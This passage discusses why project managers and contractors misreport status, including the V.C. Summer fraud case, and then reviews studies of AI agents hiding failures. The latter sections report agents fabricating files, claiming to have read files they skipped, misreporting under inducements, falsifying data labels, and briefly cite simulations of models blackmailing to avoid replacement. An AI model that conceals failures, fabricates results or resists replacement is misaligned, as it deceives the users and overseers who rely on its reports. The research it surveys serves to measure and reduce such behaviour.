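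Student samples are a separate weakness. Park argues that the task needed no specialized knowledge and that his participants had worked for an average of two and a half years. That is enough experience to understand a software bug, but it may not be enough to know how a senior executive treats people who bring bad news. This limitation would matter more in an experiment on climate than in one on the size of the damage. The professionals in Tan and colleagues' experiments are better placed to judge how executives react, although they too were answering questions about an imaginary job.

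### The recipient's power over the reporter

Surveys avoid the imaginary job by asking people about projects they have actually worked on. The largest is the 2009 survey by Iacovou, Thompson and Smith, who asked 561 project managers about their reports to the executive responsible for the project. They studied five features of the relationship:

- the executive's power over the project manager
- the project manager's trust in the executive
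- the quality of the executive's own communication
- the executive's familiarity with how people develop information systems
- whether the two worked for the same organization

Power, trust and communication were directly related to biased reporting. The executive's employer and familiarity with the work were related to it only through other factors. For instance, an executive who does not understand software might communicate badly about it, and the project manager might then tell her less.

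Keil and colleagues single out the executive's power over the project manager's future career as a factor in optimistic biasing. The more power the executive had, the more optimistically the project manager biased her reports. This complicates the usual advice to put a senior executive in charge of an important project. The executive can get the project money and staff, but the same authority gives the project manager a reason to hide bad news.

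Employees may also hold back bad news because an executive is personally attached to the project. In another study that Keil and colleagues describe, project managers said they would be less willing to report truthfully if a senior manager had conceived the project and repeatedly championed it. One interviewee said that giving a senior executive bad news about such a project would probably be "career suicide".

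Jang and Oh extended the 2009 survey with 257 project managers in the Korean information systems industry. They measured power with questions such as whether the senior manager could influence the project manager's promotion. To measure optimistic reporting, they asked whether the project manager had made a problem look smaller than it was or exaggerated an achievement. Again, more powerful senior managers received more optimistic reports. Senior managers also had more power on projects that interested the chief executive. The chief executive's interest had no direct link with optimistic reporting, but may have encouraged it indirectly by giving senior managers more power.

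Jang and Oh found no significant effect of optimistic reporting on project performance, so they did not confirm the harm that the 2009 survey had suggested. Pessimistic reporting was associated with worse reports and worse performance. This is closer to Kaufmann and Kock's result from company records. But managers whose projects went badly may have had more real bad news to report, and may remember their pessimistic reports as exaggerated because their superiors treated them that way.

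A survey also can't easily show that power itself causes the bias, because powerful executives tend to run big and important projects, which may attract bias for other reasons. In a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies, researchers found more biased reporting on projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. The manager of a large project may give optimistic reports because the executive can end her career, because so many people have publicly committed themselves to the project, or because nobody checks the reports.

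These 91 answers seem to conflict with Park's experiment, in which higher stakes made people more willing to report, but the stakes were of different kinds. Park's participants thought about strangers who would die or lose their savings, and risked nothing themselves. On an important government project, the harm from silence may be distant and hard to picture, while the reporter can easily picture telling an executive that the project is red. Reminding her how important the project is might therefore increase the pressure to report green, while reminding her what a failure would do to patients might reduce it. None of these studies tested such reminders on a real project.

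### Ambition, risk-taking and workplace rules

Keil and colleagues describe a survey of about 250 team members on state government projects, in which people who liked taking risks or had higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport. Both results are plausible, because hiding a delay is a gamble that the team will catch up before anyone notices, and an ambitious employee has more to lose from a bad report. But she also has more to lose from being caught, so the survey suggests that ambitious people either think they are unlikely to be caught or care more about the next promotion than about later trouble.

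For *The Impact of Organizational Ethical Climate on Reporting Behaviors*, Smith, Thompson and Iacovou (2006) surveyed team members on a range of current IT projects in an eastern US state about their workplace's ethical climate and how they reported to their project managers. The team members included IT specialists, users and vendors' staff. The researchers mailed 500 questionnaires and received 228 usable replies. The questions about climate covered whether people mainly looked after themselves, followed rules and professional codes strictly, and had a team spirit.

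People who described their organization as self-interested admitted to more misreporting (a path coefficient of 0.30), and those who described it as rule-following admitted to less (−0.15). Team spirit had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected friendly teams to exchange information more openly. This may be partly because respondents who saw a lot of team spirit usually saw little self-interest (a correlation of −0.62), which made the two effects hard to separate. On its own, team spirit was associated with slightly less misreporting (−0.14). But a close team can also discourage candour, since a member who reports a problem may be exposing a friend's mistake.

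All the climate measures together explained only 10 percent of the variation in misreporting, so a sponsor who knew how employees saw their organization would know very little about whether a particular employee was telling the truth. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Employees who misreport may describe the climate as self-interested because they prefer to believe that everyone around them is selfish.

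The questionnaire shows how hard it is to get people to admit to misreporting. Before the questions, Smith and colleagues told respondents that it is sometimes necessary to hold back information or change its nature, and promised strict anonymity. Both probably made admissions easier. But the state auditor and an executive from the respondent's own organization had signed the cover letter with the researchers. The researchers credit these endorsements with improving the response rate, yet a team member who regularly altered his reports might well have hesitated to say so in a survey the auditor had endorsed. If the people with the most to hide gave the most cautious answers, the real effect of the climate could be larger than the survey found.

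Some of the questions also covered behaviour that may be harmless. One asked how much project information the respondent had to change before passing it on. A team member who condenses ten pages of test results into one paragraph changes a great deal, and this may help the project manager. Another asked how often the respondent altered progress reports to fit the project manager's expectations. That is much closer to optimistic biasing, although some respondents may have been thinking of the expected format. The survey combined these answers into a single score, so a person who summarizes conscientiously could score somewhat like one who hides delays.

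Keil and colleagues nevertheless advise executives to be wary of optimists and risk-takers when choosing project managers, and to measure the climate with the same kind of questionnaire. Measuring the climate seems reasonable, since it can differ between units of one organization and executives can act on a bad result. Choosing managers by personality is harder to justify on this evidence. An organization that rejected all ambitious or risk-taking candidates would lose many capable managers, and those who remained would still report to an executive with power over their careers.

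## Why contractors and project promoters overstate progress

An outside company's employees have the same reasons to soften bad news as anyone else, and the company has reasons of its own. The project manager in the hospital example works for the software company. If she tells the sponsor that the link to the patient records has failed its test, she may look incompetent and her employer may lose a payment or a future contract, so her managers may want to edit her report before the sponsor reads it.

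### What a contract changes

Suppose the contract pays the company $200,000 once the link is complete, which is due on 1 March. On that day the link works for most patients but drops some allergies. If the company reports the link as complete, it collects the money and can repair the fault later as an ordinary defect. If it reports a three-week delay, it must pay its programmers until then without the hospital's money. The company gains from a generous reading of "complete", and it usually knows much better than the hospital whether that reading is fair.

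The hope of further work can lead a contractor either to report problems or to hide them. If a hospital will choose the supplier of its new billing system in April, a contractor already working for it has a strong reason to look competent until then. But if the two expect to work together for ten years, the hospital will eventually discover most of what the contractor hides, and a reputation for honesty may be worth more to the contractor than looking competent for a month. The temptation to hide problems is probably greatest when the client decides about the next contract before it can test the current work.

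The risk of a lawsuit can also discourage contractors from reporting delays candidly. A contractor that admits in writing that its own mistake caused a delay may give the client evidence for a claim. Many contracts include liquidated damages, which are sums the contractor agrees in advance to pay if it misses a date. A cautious lawyer might prefer a report that mentions the delay but not its cause, or one that blames the client for sending data late. But a contractor that knowingly conceals a delay may be liable for fraud as well as for being late.

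A client may have no right to see evidence of a contractor's progress. An executive can ask her own programmers to show her the failed tests, but a contractor keeps its test results on its own computers and may show only what the contract requires.

None of this proves that contractors report less honestly than employees. Some contractors have reason to exaggerate their problems, for instance to get a later deadline. Contractors that bill by the hour also lose less from a delay. In the 2009 survey, reporting to an executive at a different organization was not directly linked to biased reporting.

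### Who reports a vendor's mistake

An outside company also changes how the client's own staff behave, because it gives them someone to blame. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, tested this with a role-playing experiment, which Park describes in detail in his dissertation. Participants imagined that they worked for a software company that had promised a customer a two-module system, and that they had just found major defects in one module. In two of the four versions, an outside supplier had built the faulty module and was contractually responsible for any resulting delay. In the other two, the participant was responsible for the module. The customer expected the system in either one month or twelve.

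The researchers recruited 192 undergraduates and randomly assigned them to the versions. They analysed 159, after dropping those who failed a comprehension check on the scenario or did not finish the questionnaire. Participants who felt able to show that the defects were not their fault were more convinced that somebody ought to report them (a path coefficient of 0.35). This feeling was also directly linked to greater willingness to tell their boss (0.16). Urgency had no significant direct link with willingness and affected it only through participants' judgments that somebody ought to report the defects (0.22) and that they themselves were responsible for doing so (0.12).

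Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives a total of about 0.26 for fault and 0.12 for urgency, so fault mattered about twice as much. But the urgency comparison was weak, because even participants with twelve months left rated the matter as fairly urgent, at about 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.4 for those with one month. The coefficients also depend on how participants perceived fault and urgency, not just on which version they read, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a comparison of the randomly assigned groups would be.

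Park and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to correct defects. I expect mixed results at best.

 A tight deadline can also lead people to keep quiet while they look for a fix, as Park acknowledges.

The chance to blame someone else may affect reporting differently in different countries. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, ran a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea, which have different ideas about saving face. When participants could not shift the blame to a vendor, Americans and Koreans did not differ significantly in their willingness to report bad news. Being able to shift the blame made the Americans significantly more willing to report it but had no statistically significant effect on the Koreans. One possible reason is that blaming a partner can itself make a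 person lose face. The experiment could also have missed a smaller effect on the Koreans.

The American result is only partly good news for a client. The hospital's IT staff may readily tell the sponsor about the software company's mistakes, but the programmer who made them is in the same position as the participants who had only themselves to blame. Park warns that relying on the client's staff will fail if the vendor can conceal the true state of its work. Staff who are eager to blame a vendor may also blame it for problems they caused themselves.

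### Honest optimism or deliberate misrepresentation

Contractors often misjudge or misstate a project before it starts, and this affects every later status report. If a software company bids six months for a job that needs ten, an honest report in the second month would reveal that the bid was wrong. Promoters, the people who propose a project and seek money for it, have the same problem when their forecasts are too low. Researchers disagree about whether these low forecasts are mainly honest mistakes or deliberate deception.

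Those who stress sincere mistakes point to optimism bias, particularly the planning fallacy, in which people plan from the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. People also tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on circumstances, so they learn little from a late project. This explanation is attractive because it does not require anyone to gain from a false forecast or many people to keep the same secret.

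Kutsch, Maylor and colleagues (2011), in *Performers, trackers, lemmings and the lost*, tried to isolate this bias by removing the other causes. They had 28 teams of six students, all with at least three years' work experience, plan and run the simulated construction of a warehouse for a fixed price. The teams had no sponsor to persuade and no funding to win. Tutors gave every team the same detailed information, taught them the planning methods and checked that they could use them. The teams then completed about 20 rounds of 15 minutes, in each of which they made decisions, received a progress report and stated whether their expected profit had changed.

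The mean forecast was a profit of £97,000, and the mean result was less than £25,000. Only seven teams beat their original forecast or came within 20 percent of it. Another seven lowered their forecasts as the results came in, though not by enough. Eleven barely changed their forecasts until late in the project and then cut them abruptly, and two of these had first raised them despite poor results. The last three teams stopped reporting once they realized how badly they would miss their targets.

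The planning tools seem to have made the teams more confident but not more accurate. In short interviews between rounds, many teams said they had great faith in their plans, and one still thought it had "a good model" after events had shown otherwise. A contractor's project manager could likewise send the client hopeful forecasts for months and sincerely believe them.

The experiment left other explanations open. The teams were competing, and tutors read their forms, so admitting failure could still be embarrassing. The three teams that stopped reporting behaved more like people withholding bad news than like optimists. A busy team could also have left its forecast unchanged without believing it. Work on the warehouse was designed to progress unevenly, so some of the first forecasts may have been wrong because the teams lacked experience with such a project.

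Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, is the best-known advocate of the other explanation, *strategic misrepresentation*, which means deliberately understating cost, time or difficulty to get a project approved or keep it going. He and his colleagues found that planners of transport projects had persistently underestimated costs across periods, places and types of project. If the errors were merely technical, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, and better forecasting methods should have reduced both. In a 2002 passage that Kutsch and colleagues quote, Flyvbjerg's team suggests that promoters have learned "that cost under-estimation pays off". A low estimate helps a project win approval, and the promoter rarely suffers much when the real cost emerges.

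The argument is strong evidence against technical error as the explanation but weaker evidence against optimism, because a psychological bias would also push forecasts in one direction and could persist despite decades of experience. Competition can produce the same pattern even if nobody is biased. Suppose five companies honestly estimate a job that will really cost $10 million, and they come up with $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 million. The estimates are right on average, but a client who picks the lowest will see costs exceed it by 25 percent. A record of overruns on approved projects is therefore not enough by itself to show that anyone lied.

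Asking practitioners what they have seen gives more direct evidence of intent. In *Confirming Distortional Behaviors in Software Cost Estimation Practice*, Magazinius and Feldt asked 48 software practitioners at eight companies how often they had seen various distortions, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Managers ordering estimates that were too low averaged 3.0 ("sometimes"), and people cutting estimates to sell an idea averaged 2.5. Honest oversights of tasks and risks averaged 3.5, and padding estimates to avoid overspending averaged 3.2. Deliberate distortion seems to be familiar in these companies, but some of it raises estimates.

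Contractors did not look clearly worse than companies that make their own products. The average score for adjusting estimates before a negotiation was 2.5 among contractors and 3.2 among manufacturers. For cutting estimates to sell ideas, it was 2.6 among contractors and 2.4 among manufacturers. Almost all the contractor answers came from project managers at one company, where only 17 percent of those invited replied, so this comparison is weak evidence about contractors in general.

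The two explanations can also apply to the same project at different times. A sales team may knowingly promise too much, and the people who later do the work may mistake the promise for a realistic plan. *The Big Bad Wolves in Your Projects or Programmes*, a 2026 paper on strategic misrepresentation from the Association for Project Management (APM), argues that projects often fail because many connected misrepresentations sustain a false story, rather than because of a single lie. APM defines strategic misrepresentation as conscious deception, yet its list of causes runs from "delusion to outright deceit" and includes unconscious bias. That breadth makes the term less useful for deciding who was dishonest, though it probably describes real projects well.

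APM recommends that project leaders invite criticism at set points, such as the first pitch and the business case, and record the assumptions behind each decision. These records could later help show whether a forecast was sincere. Seeing how similar projects ended may lead an honest optimist to correct her forecast, but a promoter who already knows the truth will look for reasons why the comparison does not apply.

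### The V.C. Summer nuclear project

After a nuclear project in South Carolina failed, investigators could compare what executives knew with what they had said, which outsiders can rarely do. In 2008 the utility SCANA and its state-owned partner, Santee Cooper, hired Westinghouse to build two reactors at the V.C. Summer power station for about $9.8 billion. Westinghouse agreed to finish Unit 2 by April 2016 and Unit 3 by January 2019. SCANA abandoned the project in July 2017, when the reactors were less than half complete and spending had reached $9 billion.

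SCANA was Westinghouse's client, but it also had to report on the project to its investors and to the state commission that regulated its electricity rates. It needed the commission's approval to raise them during construction. It also expected $1.4 billion in federal tax credits, which it would lose if the reactors were not finished by the start of 2021. Kevin Marsh, the chief executive, and Stephen Byrne, who oversaw nuclear operations, received bonuses that depended partly on their oversight of the project.

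The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SCANA and both men. In the SEC's *Complaint* (2020), its lawyers alleged that the executives had repeatedly heard one thing and said another:

| | What executives heard or said internally | What they said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | SCANA's nuclear team had "no confidence" that Westinghouse would finish Unit 3 by the end of 2020 | Two days later, Byrne gave investors completion dates of June 2019 and June 2020 |
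| October 2015 | Bechtel, an engineering company, expected Unit 2 in December 2020 at the earliest and Unit 3 in June 2022 at the earliest | Within a month, Marsh and Byrne testified to the commission about a new agreement that moved the dates by only 60 days |
| July 2016 | Byrne told the board that the project was missing most of its milestones | Two days later, he told investors he saw nothing to change the dates of August 2019 and August 2020 |

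The October 2015 agreement also changed Westinghouse's incentives. Westinghouse guaranteed the August dates and agreed to pay liquidated damages if it missed them. The owners could switch to a fixed price, which would make Westinghouse bear the cost of delays, and SCANA took that option in May 2016. These terms gave Westinghouse a reason to work faster, but also a reason to understate how late it was.

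That September, Marsh asked Jeffrey Benjamin, a senior Westinghouse executive, whether he knew of anything that made the guaranteed dates unachievable. Benjamin replied, "No, nothing today," according to Byrne's notes, which the Justice Department quotes in its *Information* (2023) charging Benjamin. According to the notes, he also gave November 2019 as the current target for Unit 2, three months after the guaranteed date, and said that even that depended on recovering lost time.

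In November, SCANA told investors that Westinghouse had "no reason to believe" it would miss the guaranteed dates. This was a stronger claim than Benjamin's, since a date can be possible and still very unlikely. In the same filing, SCANA mentioned that Westinghouse had reported "significant risks" to the schedule, but it did not disclose that the owners had already concluded the dates were unrealistic. Benjamin's answer therefore did not deceive SCANA's leaders about the schedule, but it gave them a reassuring statement from the contractor to pass on.

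Marsh and Byrne pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Marsh received two years in prison and Byrne 15 months, according to the Justice Department's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct*. Carl Churchman, Westinghouse's project director, received six months of home detention for lying to federal investigators. Westinghouse agreed to cooperate and pay $21.25 million to help low-income customers. SCANA and its electricity subsidiary settled with the SEC and agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and give up $112.5 million plus interest (SEC, 2020).

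A grand jury charged Benjamin with sixteen felonies, including conspiracy and wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Top Westinghouse Nuclear Executive Charged*. He eventually pleaded guilty to a single charge of aiding and abetting SCANA's failure to keep accurate records, and received a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors said he had not adequately conveyed the risk to the schedule and had not used his position to get SCANA's false filing corrected.

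The guilty pleas make it unlikely that honest optimism explains what SCANA's executives told the public. They are weaker evidence of what Westinghouse's managers believed, since some may have sincerely hoped to recover the lost time. The case also cannot show how common such deception is. Prosecutors can bring charges when documents show that executives knew the truth, but there may be no crime to prosecute when a project fails just as badly under managers who believed their forecasts.

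## What AI agents report when a task fails

SCANA's executives had bonuses, tax credits and a regulator to think about when they misreported their project. An AI agent has none of these, but it can give its user an equally false report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents hide failures from the people they work for, a question they took from research on human subordinates, including Athanassiades's 1973 work.

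The study compared the agent's final report with its execution record. An evaluator gives each a score of 1 if it shows that the agent reached the user's goal and 0 if it does not. Upward deception occurs when the report shows success (1) but the record shows failure (0). An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both, so its report does not count as upward deception.

### Broken tools and missing files

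Guo and colleagues prepared 200 tasks, in fields such as medicine, law and economics, that an agent could not complete as asked. In some, the user attached a file and asked a question about it, but the tool for opening the file was broken or the file did not contain the answer. In others, the agent could not open the right file but could open one with a similar name in the same folder. In the rest, the user asked the agent to download and work with a document, but the agent had no download tool or the document did not exist. The users never encouraged the agent to lie, and it only had to say what had gone wrong.

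The researchers tried the tasks on 11 models in wide use in 2025, and GPT-5, which was also one of the 11, judged the answers. This table gives the share of tasks in which the agent hid the problem:

| Problem | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The reading tool was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The agent used a similar file instead | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
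| There was no download tool | 72.0% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The document did not exist online | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

When the document did not exist, agents fabricated it in 45 percent of tasks on average, saved it under the requested name and treated it as real. Guo and colleagues did not count a case as fabrication if the agent gave any hint that the file was a placeholder. GPT-5 often made up the file too, but it always labelled it as a placeholder, so its rate was zero. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to deceive less, which probably helped. But GPT-5 still hid that the reading tool was broken in 62.5 percent of tasks, exactly the average, so the training did not carry over to every kind of failure.

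These percentages show how often agents hide a failure when one occurs, not how often a user receives a false report. If 2 percent of a user's tasks ran into a problem like these and the agent hid 60 percent of them, only 12 in every 1,000 reports would conceal such a failure. The user would have little reason to distrust any given report, which would make the 12 harder to catch.

### What made the agents disclose more

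Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions to see what mattered. They used three models that had hidden problems especially often, so the effects may be different in more candid ones. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent hid the problem, before and after each change:

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-k2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
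| Ask only for the download, with no follow-up task | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

Many of the original tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left an agent that followed instructions no room to say it could not open the file. A project manager whose monthly form allows only a status colour has a similar problem, although she can also phone the sponsor. Some of the concealment in the main results therefore happened because agents followed the format instruction. But when agents were free to explain, they still hid the problem about half the time or more.

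Telling the agents to report problems helped at least as much, and a user can do it in one sentence. Even then, the agents did not disclose between a quarter and a half of the problems. Other changes helped less. Without a follow-up task, all three models disclosed failed downloads more often, though GLM-4.5 only slightly, and none fabricated fewer files. Removing the description of the document's contents made almost no difference, although that description might have made the document easier to fake.

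For the conference version of the study, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a tool for reporting failure. Concealment of the broken reading tool fell from 92.5 to 25 percent, and fabrication of nonexistent documents fell from 62.5 to 27.5 percent. The reporting tool had much less effect when the agent could use a similar file (52.5 to 45 percent) or had no download tool (97.5 to 87.5 percent). Perhaps an agent that has found a substitute no longer treats the task as failed, and so does not report a failure.

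### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and their developers have worked on the problem since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes two relevant tests. The first uses coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to elicit false claims from models, such as a claim to have verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In the second, which resembles the broken-tool tests of 2025, the task normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra.

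Anthropic reports progress as well. According to its June 2026 system card, as quoted in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest models from both companies are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, though an agent that doesn't cheat can still describe its work badly.

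Outside researchers have found much higher rates with a different test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. They did not break any tools or pressure the agents, and they made sure each model could hold all the files in its working memory. They also asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

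The agent left at least one file completely unread in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. It misled the user in 80.4 percent of these incomplete reviews, either by claiming to have read everything (52.8 percent) or by not mentioning the unread files (27.5 percent). When it falsely claimed to have read everything, it missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent when it read at least part of every file.

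Claude Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, a rate far above 4.6 percent. The difference comes from the tasks, which Smyth and colleagues made long and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Neither number is a fixed property of the model, since how often an agent misreports depends on the kind of work.

The circumstances matter too. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks for nine models, most of them from 2026. Both versions of a task contain the same facts and tools, but one adds an inducement to misreport: a threat, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting demand. These are the average shares of runs in which the agent's words or actions misrepresented the situation:

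| Kind of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Models that rarely misreported in neutral conditions could still misreport often when given an inducement. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3 percent to almost 100 percent. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest neutral rate of any model, at 2.2 percent, but its rate rose to 36.8 percent with an inducement. An AI model judged the results and agreed with human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

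Some of the inducements come close to an order to misreport. In one task, new evidence contradicts an earlier assessment, but the department insists on keeping the original conclusion without reopening the review. In such cases, as on the CONFIRM project, whoever gave the instruction shares the blame for a false report. Anthropic describes a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5.1, which complies more often than other recent Claude models when instructed to assert something it knows to be false.

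### Whether "deception" is the right word

People who accuse a project manager of deception usually mean that she knew the truth. Prosecutors in the V.C. Summer case could point to notes and internal warnings that showed what the executives had heard. The definition of upward deception does not require the agent to know the truth, so it includes both error and bias, which the two-stage model of human reporting separates. Guo and colleagues say they do not mean a "maliciously learned policy", but they also write that the agent "exploits" how little the user can see, which strongly suggests a motive.

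Other researchers use more neutral terms. Smyth and colleagues call a false claim of completed work "overclaiming", without inferring intent. *MCAIR* (2026) uses "completion unfaithfulness" for a mismatch between claimed and actual completion, which it does not treat as evidence of intentional deception. It also defines the opposite mismatch, in which an agent completes the task but does not claim to have done so. This would correspond to a pessimistic status report.

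In some cases, the record does show that the agent had registered the failure. Few managers would call an employee's false report an honest mistake if her own notes recorded the failure. One agent in the 2025 study was looking for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. It logged "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out its cheating in summaries for the user, while describing the same conduct as cheating in its own reasoning.

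The paired tasks of Xu and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. The facts are the same in both versions, so a model that cannot read an error message should make mistakes equally often in each. The large increase under inducement therefore looks more like bias than error. But the increase does not prove that the agent wanted the user to believe something false. A model may pick up from the prompt what sort of report people expect in such a situation, and write it.

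Plain mistakes probably explain more of the false claims in the file reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely misreported in the neutral tool tasks but misled the user in 56 of its 59 incomplete file reviews, although neither task gave it an inducement to do so. One difference is that a broken tool returns an error message, while skipping a file produces none. The agent has to notice the gap by comparing the list of files with the ones it opened. Smyth and colleagues point out that this evidence was already in the agent's context, but the agent may still have overlooked it, as people overlook papers on their desks.

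*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly claim success, also found that agents made more of these claims on easier tasks, because they stopped after very little exploration. That looks like carelessness, since a person hiding trouble would be expected to do it more on hard tasks, where there is more to hide.

All these cases can accurately be called misleading reports. "Deception" fits best when the record shows that the agent registered the failure and then reported success, and nobody has established what share of the cases fit that description. The right remedy depends on whether the agent knew about the failure. An agent that overlooks an unread file needs something to point it out, while one that has written "None" in its log already has the information and needs a reason, or better training, to report it.

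### Causes in people and in agents

The causes that researchers have found in people carry over to agents unevenly:

| Cause in people | In AI agents |
|---|---|
| Fear for a career | Absent, though threats in the prompt increase false reports |
| Saving face | Unknown |
| Approval of good-looking results | Likely, mostly through training |
| Private knowledge | Present |
| Misjudging one's own work | Probably common, but nobody knows how common |
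| Layers of reporting | Present, with a different mechanism |

**Fear for a career.** An agent has no salary, promotion or next job to lose. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested misreported without being threatened, so agents can misreport without the pressure that surveys have linked to biased reports by project managers. Threats can still add to the problem. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an editor warns that a missed deadline will mean failure and possibly replacement. On tool tasks, such pressure increased false reports in all nine models, but it had the weakest effect of the four inducements for seven of them. Rewards had the strongest effect for eight. If this holds outside the test, a user who avoids threats but promises a bonus for success may get more false reports.

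Some agent behaviour looks like saving face. OpenAI describes a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When a human asked about it afterwards, the model sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. A person who did this would probably be protecting their image, but a language model may just be staying consistent with what it has already written. To learn more, researchers could repeat Park and colleagues' experiment with agents and see whether they report a defect more readily when someone else caused it.

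Developers train models by rewarding answers that a human or automated grader considers good. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim gets the same reward as a true one, and more than an honest admission of failure. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. OpenAI then gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews.

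A second explanation could hold even if the grader never accepted a false claim. The tasks in training may have been easy enough for the model to finish every one it claimed to have finished. Doing the work and saying it was done would then have earned the same rewards, and the model could have learned either. The difference would appear only after release, on a task so long that claiming to have finished takes much less work than finishing. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. Both are about past rewards, whereas an employee who reports a delayed project as on schedule is usually seeking future approval.

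An agent usually knows more about its work than the user does, because its context contains everything its tools returned and the user normally sees a few paragraphs. When Xu and colleagues told agents that nobody would check much, false reports rose in every model. Under inducement, the rates were above 70 percent in medicine, law and finance but 37 percent in software engineering, where tests can expose a false claim. The coding tasks also differed in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

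Some agents delegate parts of a task to subagents and combine the subagents' reports, much as a project manager combines her team's. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further reviews with six models, half with required delegation and half with none. The Claude and GPT models were more likely to read every file when they delegated. Among the reviews that still had gaps, the share that misled the user rose with delegation for the Claude models and stayed near 100 percent for the GPT models.

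In the worked example of green shifting, managers knowingly turned red reports green. A top-level agent can give a false report without knowing it is false. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If it does so when a subagent has skipped a file without saying so, the final report will be false.

### The dispute over principal-agent theory

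Economists analyse delegation with principal-agent theory. A principal gives work to an agent (any person or company) who knows more about the work and has different goals. The agent may secretly put in less effort than agreed (moral hazard) or misrepresent their abilities before getting the job (adverse selection). Economists look for rules, such as inspections or payment by results, that make it in the agent's interest to do what the principal wants.

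Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply principal-agent theory to systems in which one AI agent supervises others, and to people who delegate to AI. Each subagent receives information that the supervisor does not automatically see. Inspecting all of it would take a human too much time, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the subagents also have goals of their own, both conditions of the theory are met. As evidence of such goals, the paper cites simulations in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets.

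One example of the remedy is a bonus for a gold miner whose effort the employer cannot see. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the employer can expect $1,000 worth of gold. If a $100 bonus for a rich find persuades him to work hard, the employer can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

Nobody has shown that an AI agent at work responds to a well-designed contract as this miner does. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption of a calculating agent suits AI better than it suits people, because developers train AI models to optimize an objective. But the miner works today because he wants tomorrow's bonus, whereas a model has dispositions that earned rewards during training and need not be seeking any reward now. Xu and colleagues found that promising a reward in the prompt does influence what agents report, though in their tasks the promise produced more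 false reports.

*Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap* (Aradhyamath, 2026) argues that principal-agent theory fails altogether for AI. On this view, delegation depends on the principal being able to observe the agent and on the agent speaking up when something is wrong. AI meets neither condition, because nobody can see inside a neural network and training on human ratings favours agreement over accuracy. The theory focuses on agents who want something different from the principal. In the paper's account, the real danger is an agent too compliant to object, because people then accept its output without proper checks and miss its errors.

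The first half of this argument fails because principal-agent theory was designed for agents whom the principal cannot watch, like the miner. An AI agent's actions are also easier to inspect than most employees' are. A hospital cannot replay what a contractor's programmers did, but an execution record lists every file the agent opened and every error it received. Opacity is a more serious problem for explaining why the agent wrote a false report. Rauba and colleagues agree that a model's inner workings are hard to interpret, but they take this as a reason to use the theory.

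The point about compliance has more support. When Guo and colleagues told agents to report problems, concealment fell by 33 to 48 percentage points. An employee hiding a delay out of self-interest would be unlikely to confess just because a form asked for honesty. The effect of the required answer format also suggests that agents often misreport because they follow the wrong part of an instruction.

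Agents can still object to misreporting. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool tasks with one inducement to misreport, then added others. With a single reward, it deceived in 58.7 percent of runs and openly refused in 24.2 percent. With all four inducements, deception fell to 19.3 percent and refusals rose to 57 percent, apparently because the manipulation had become obvious.

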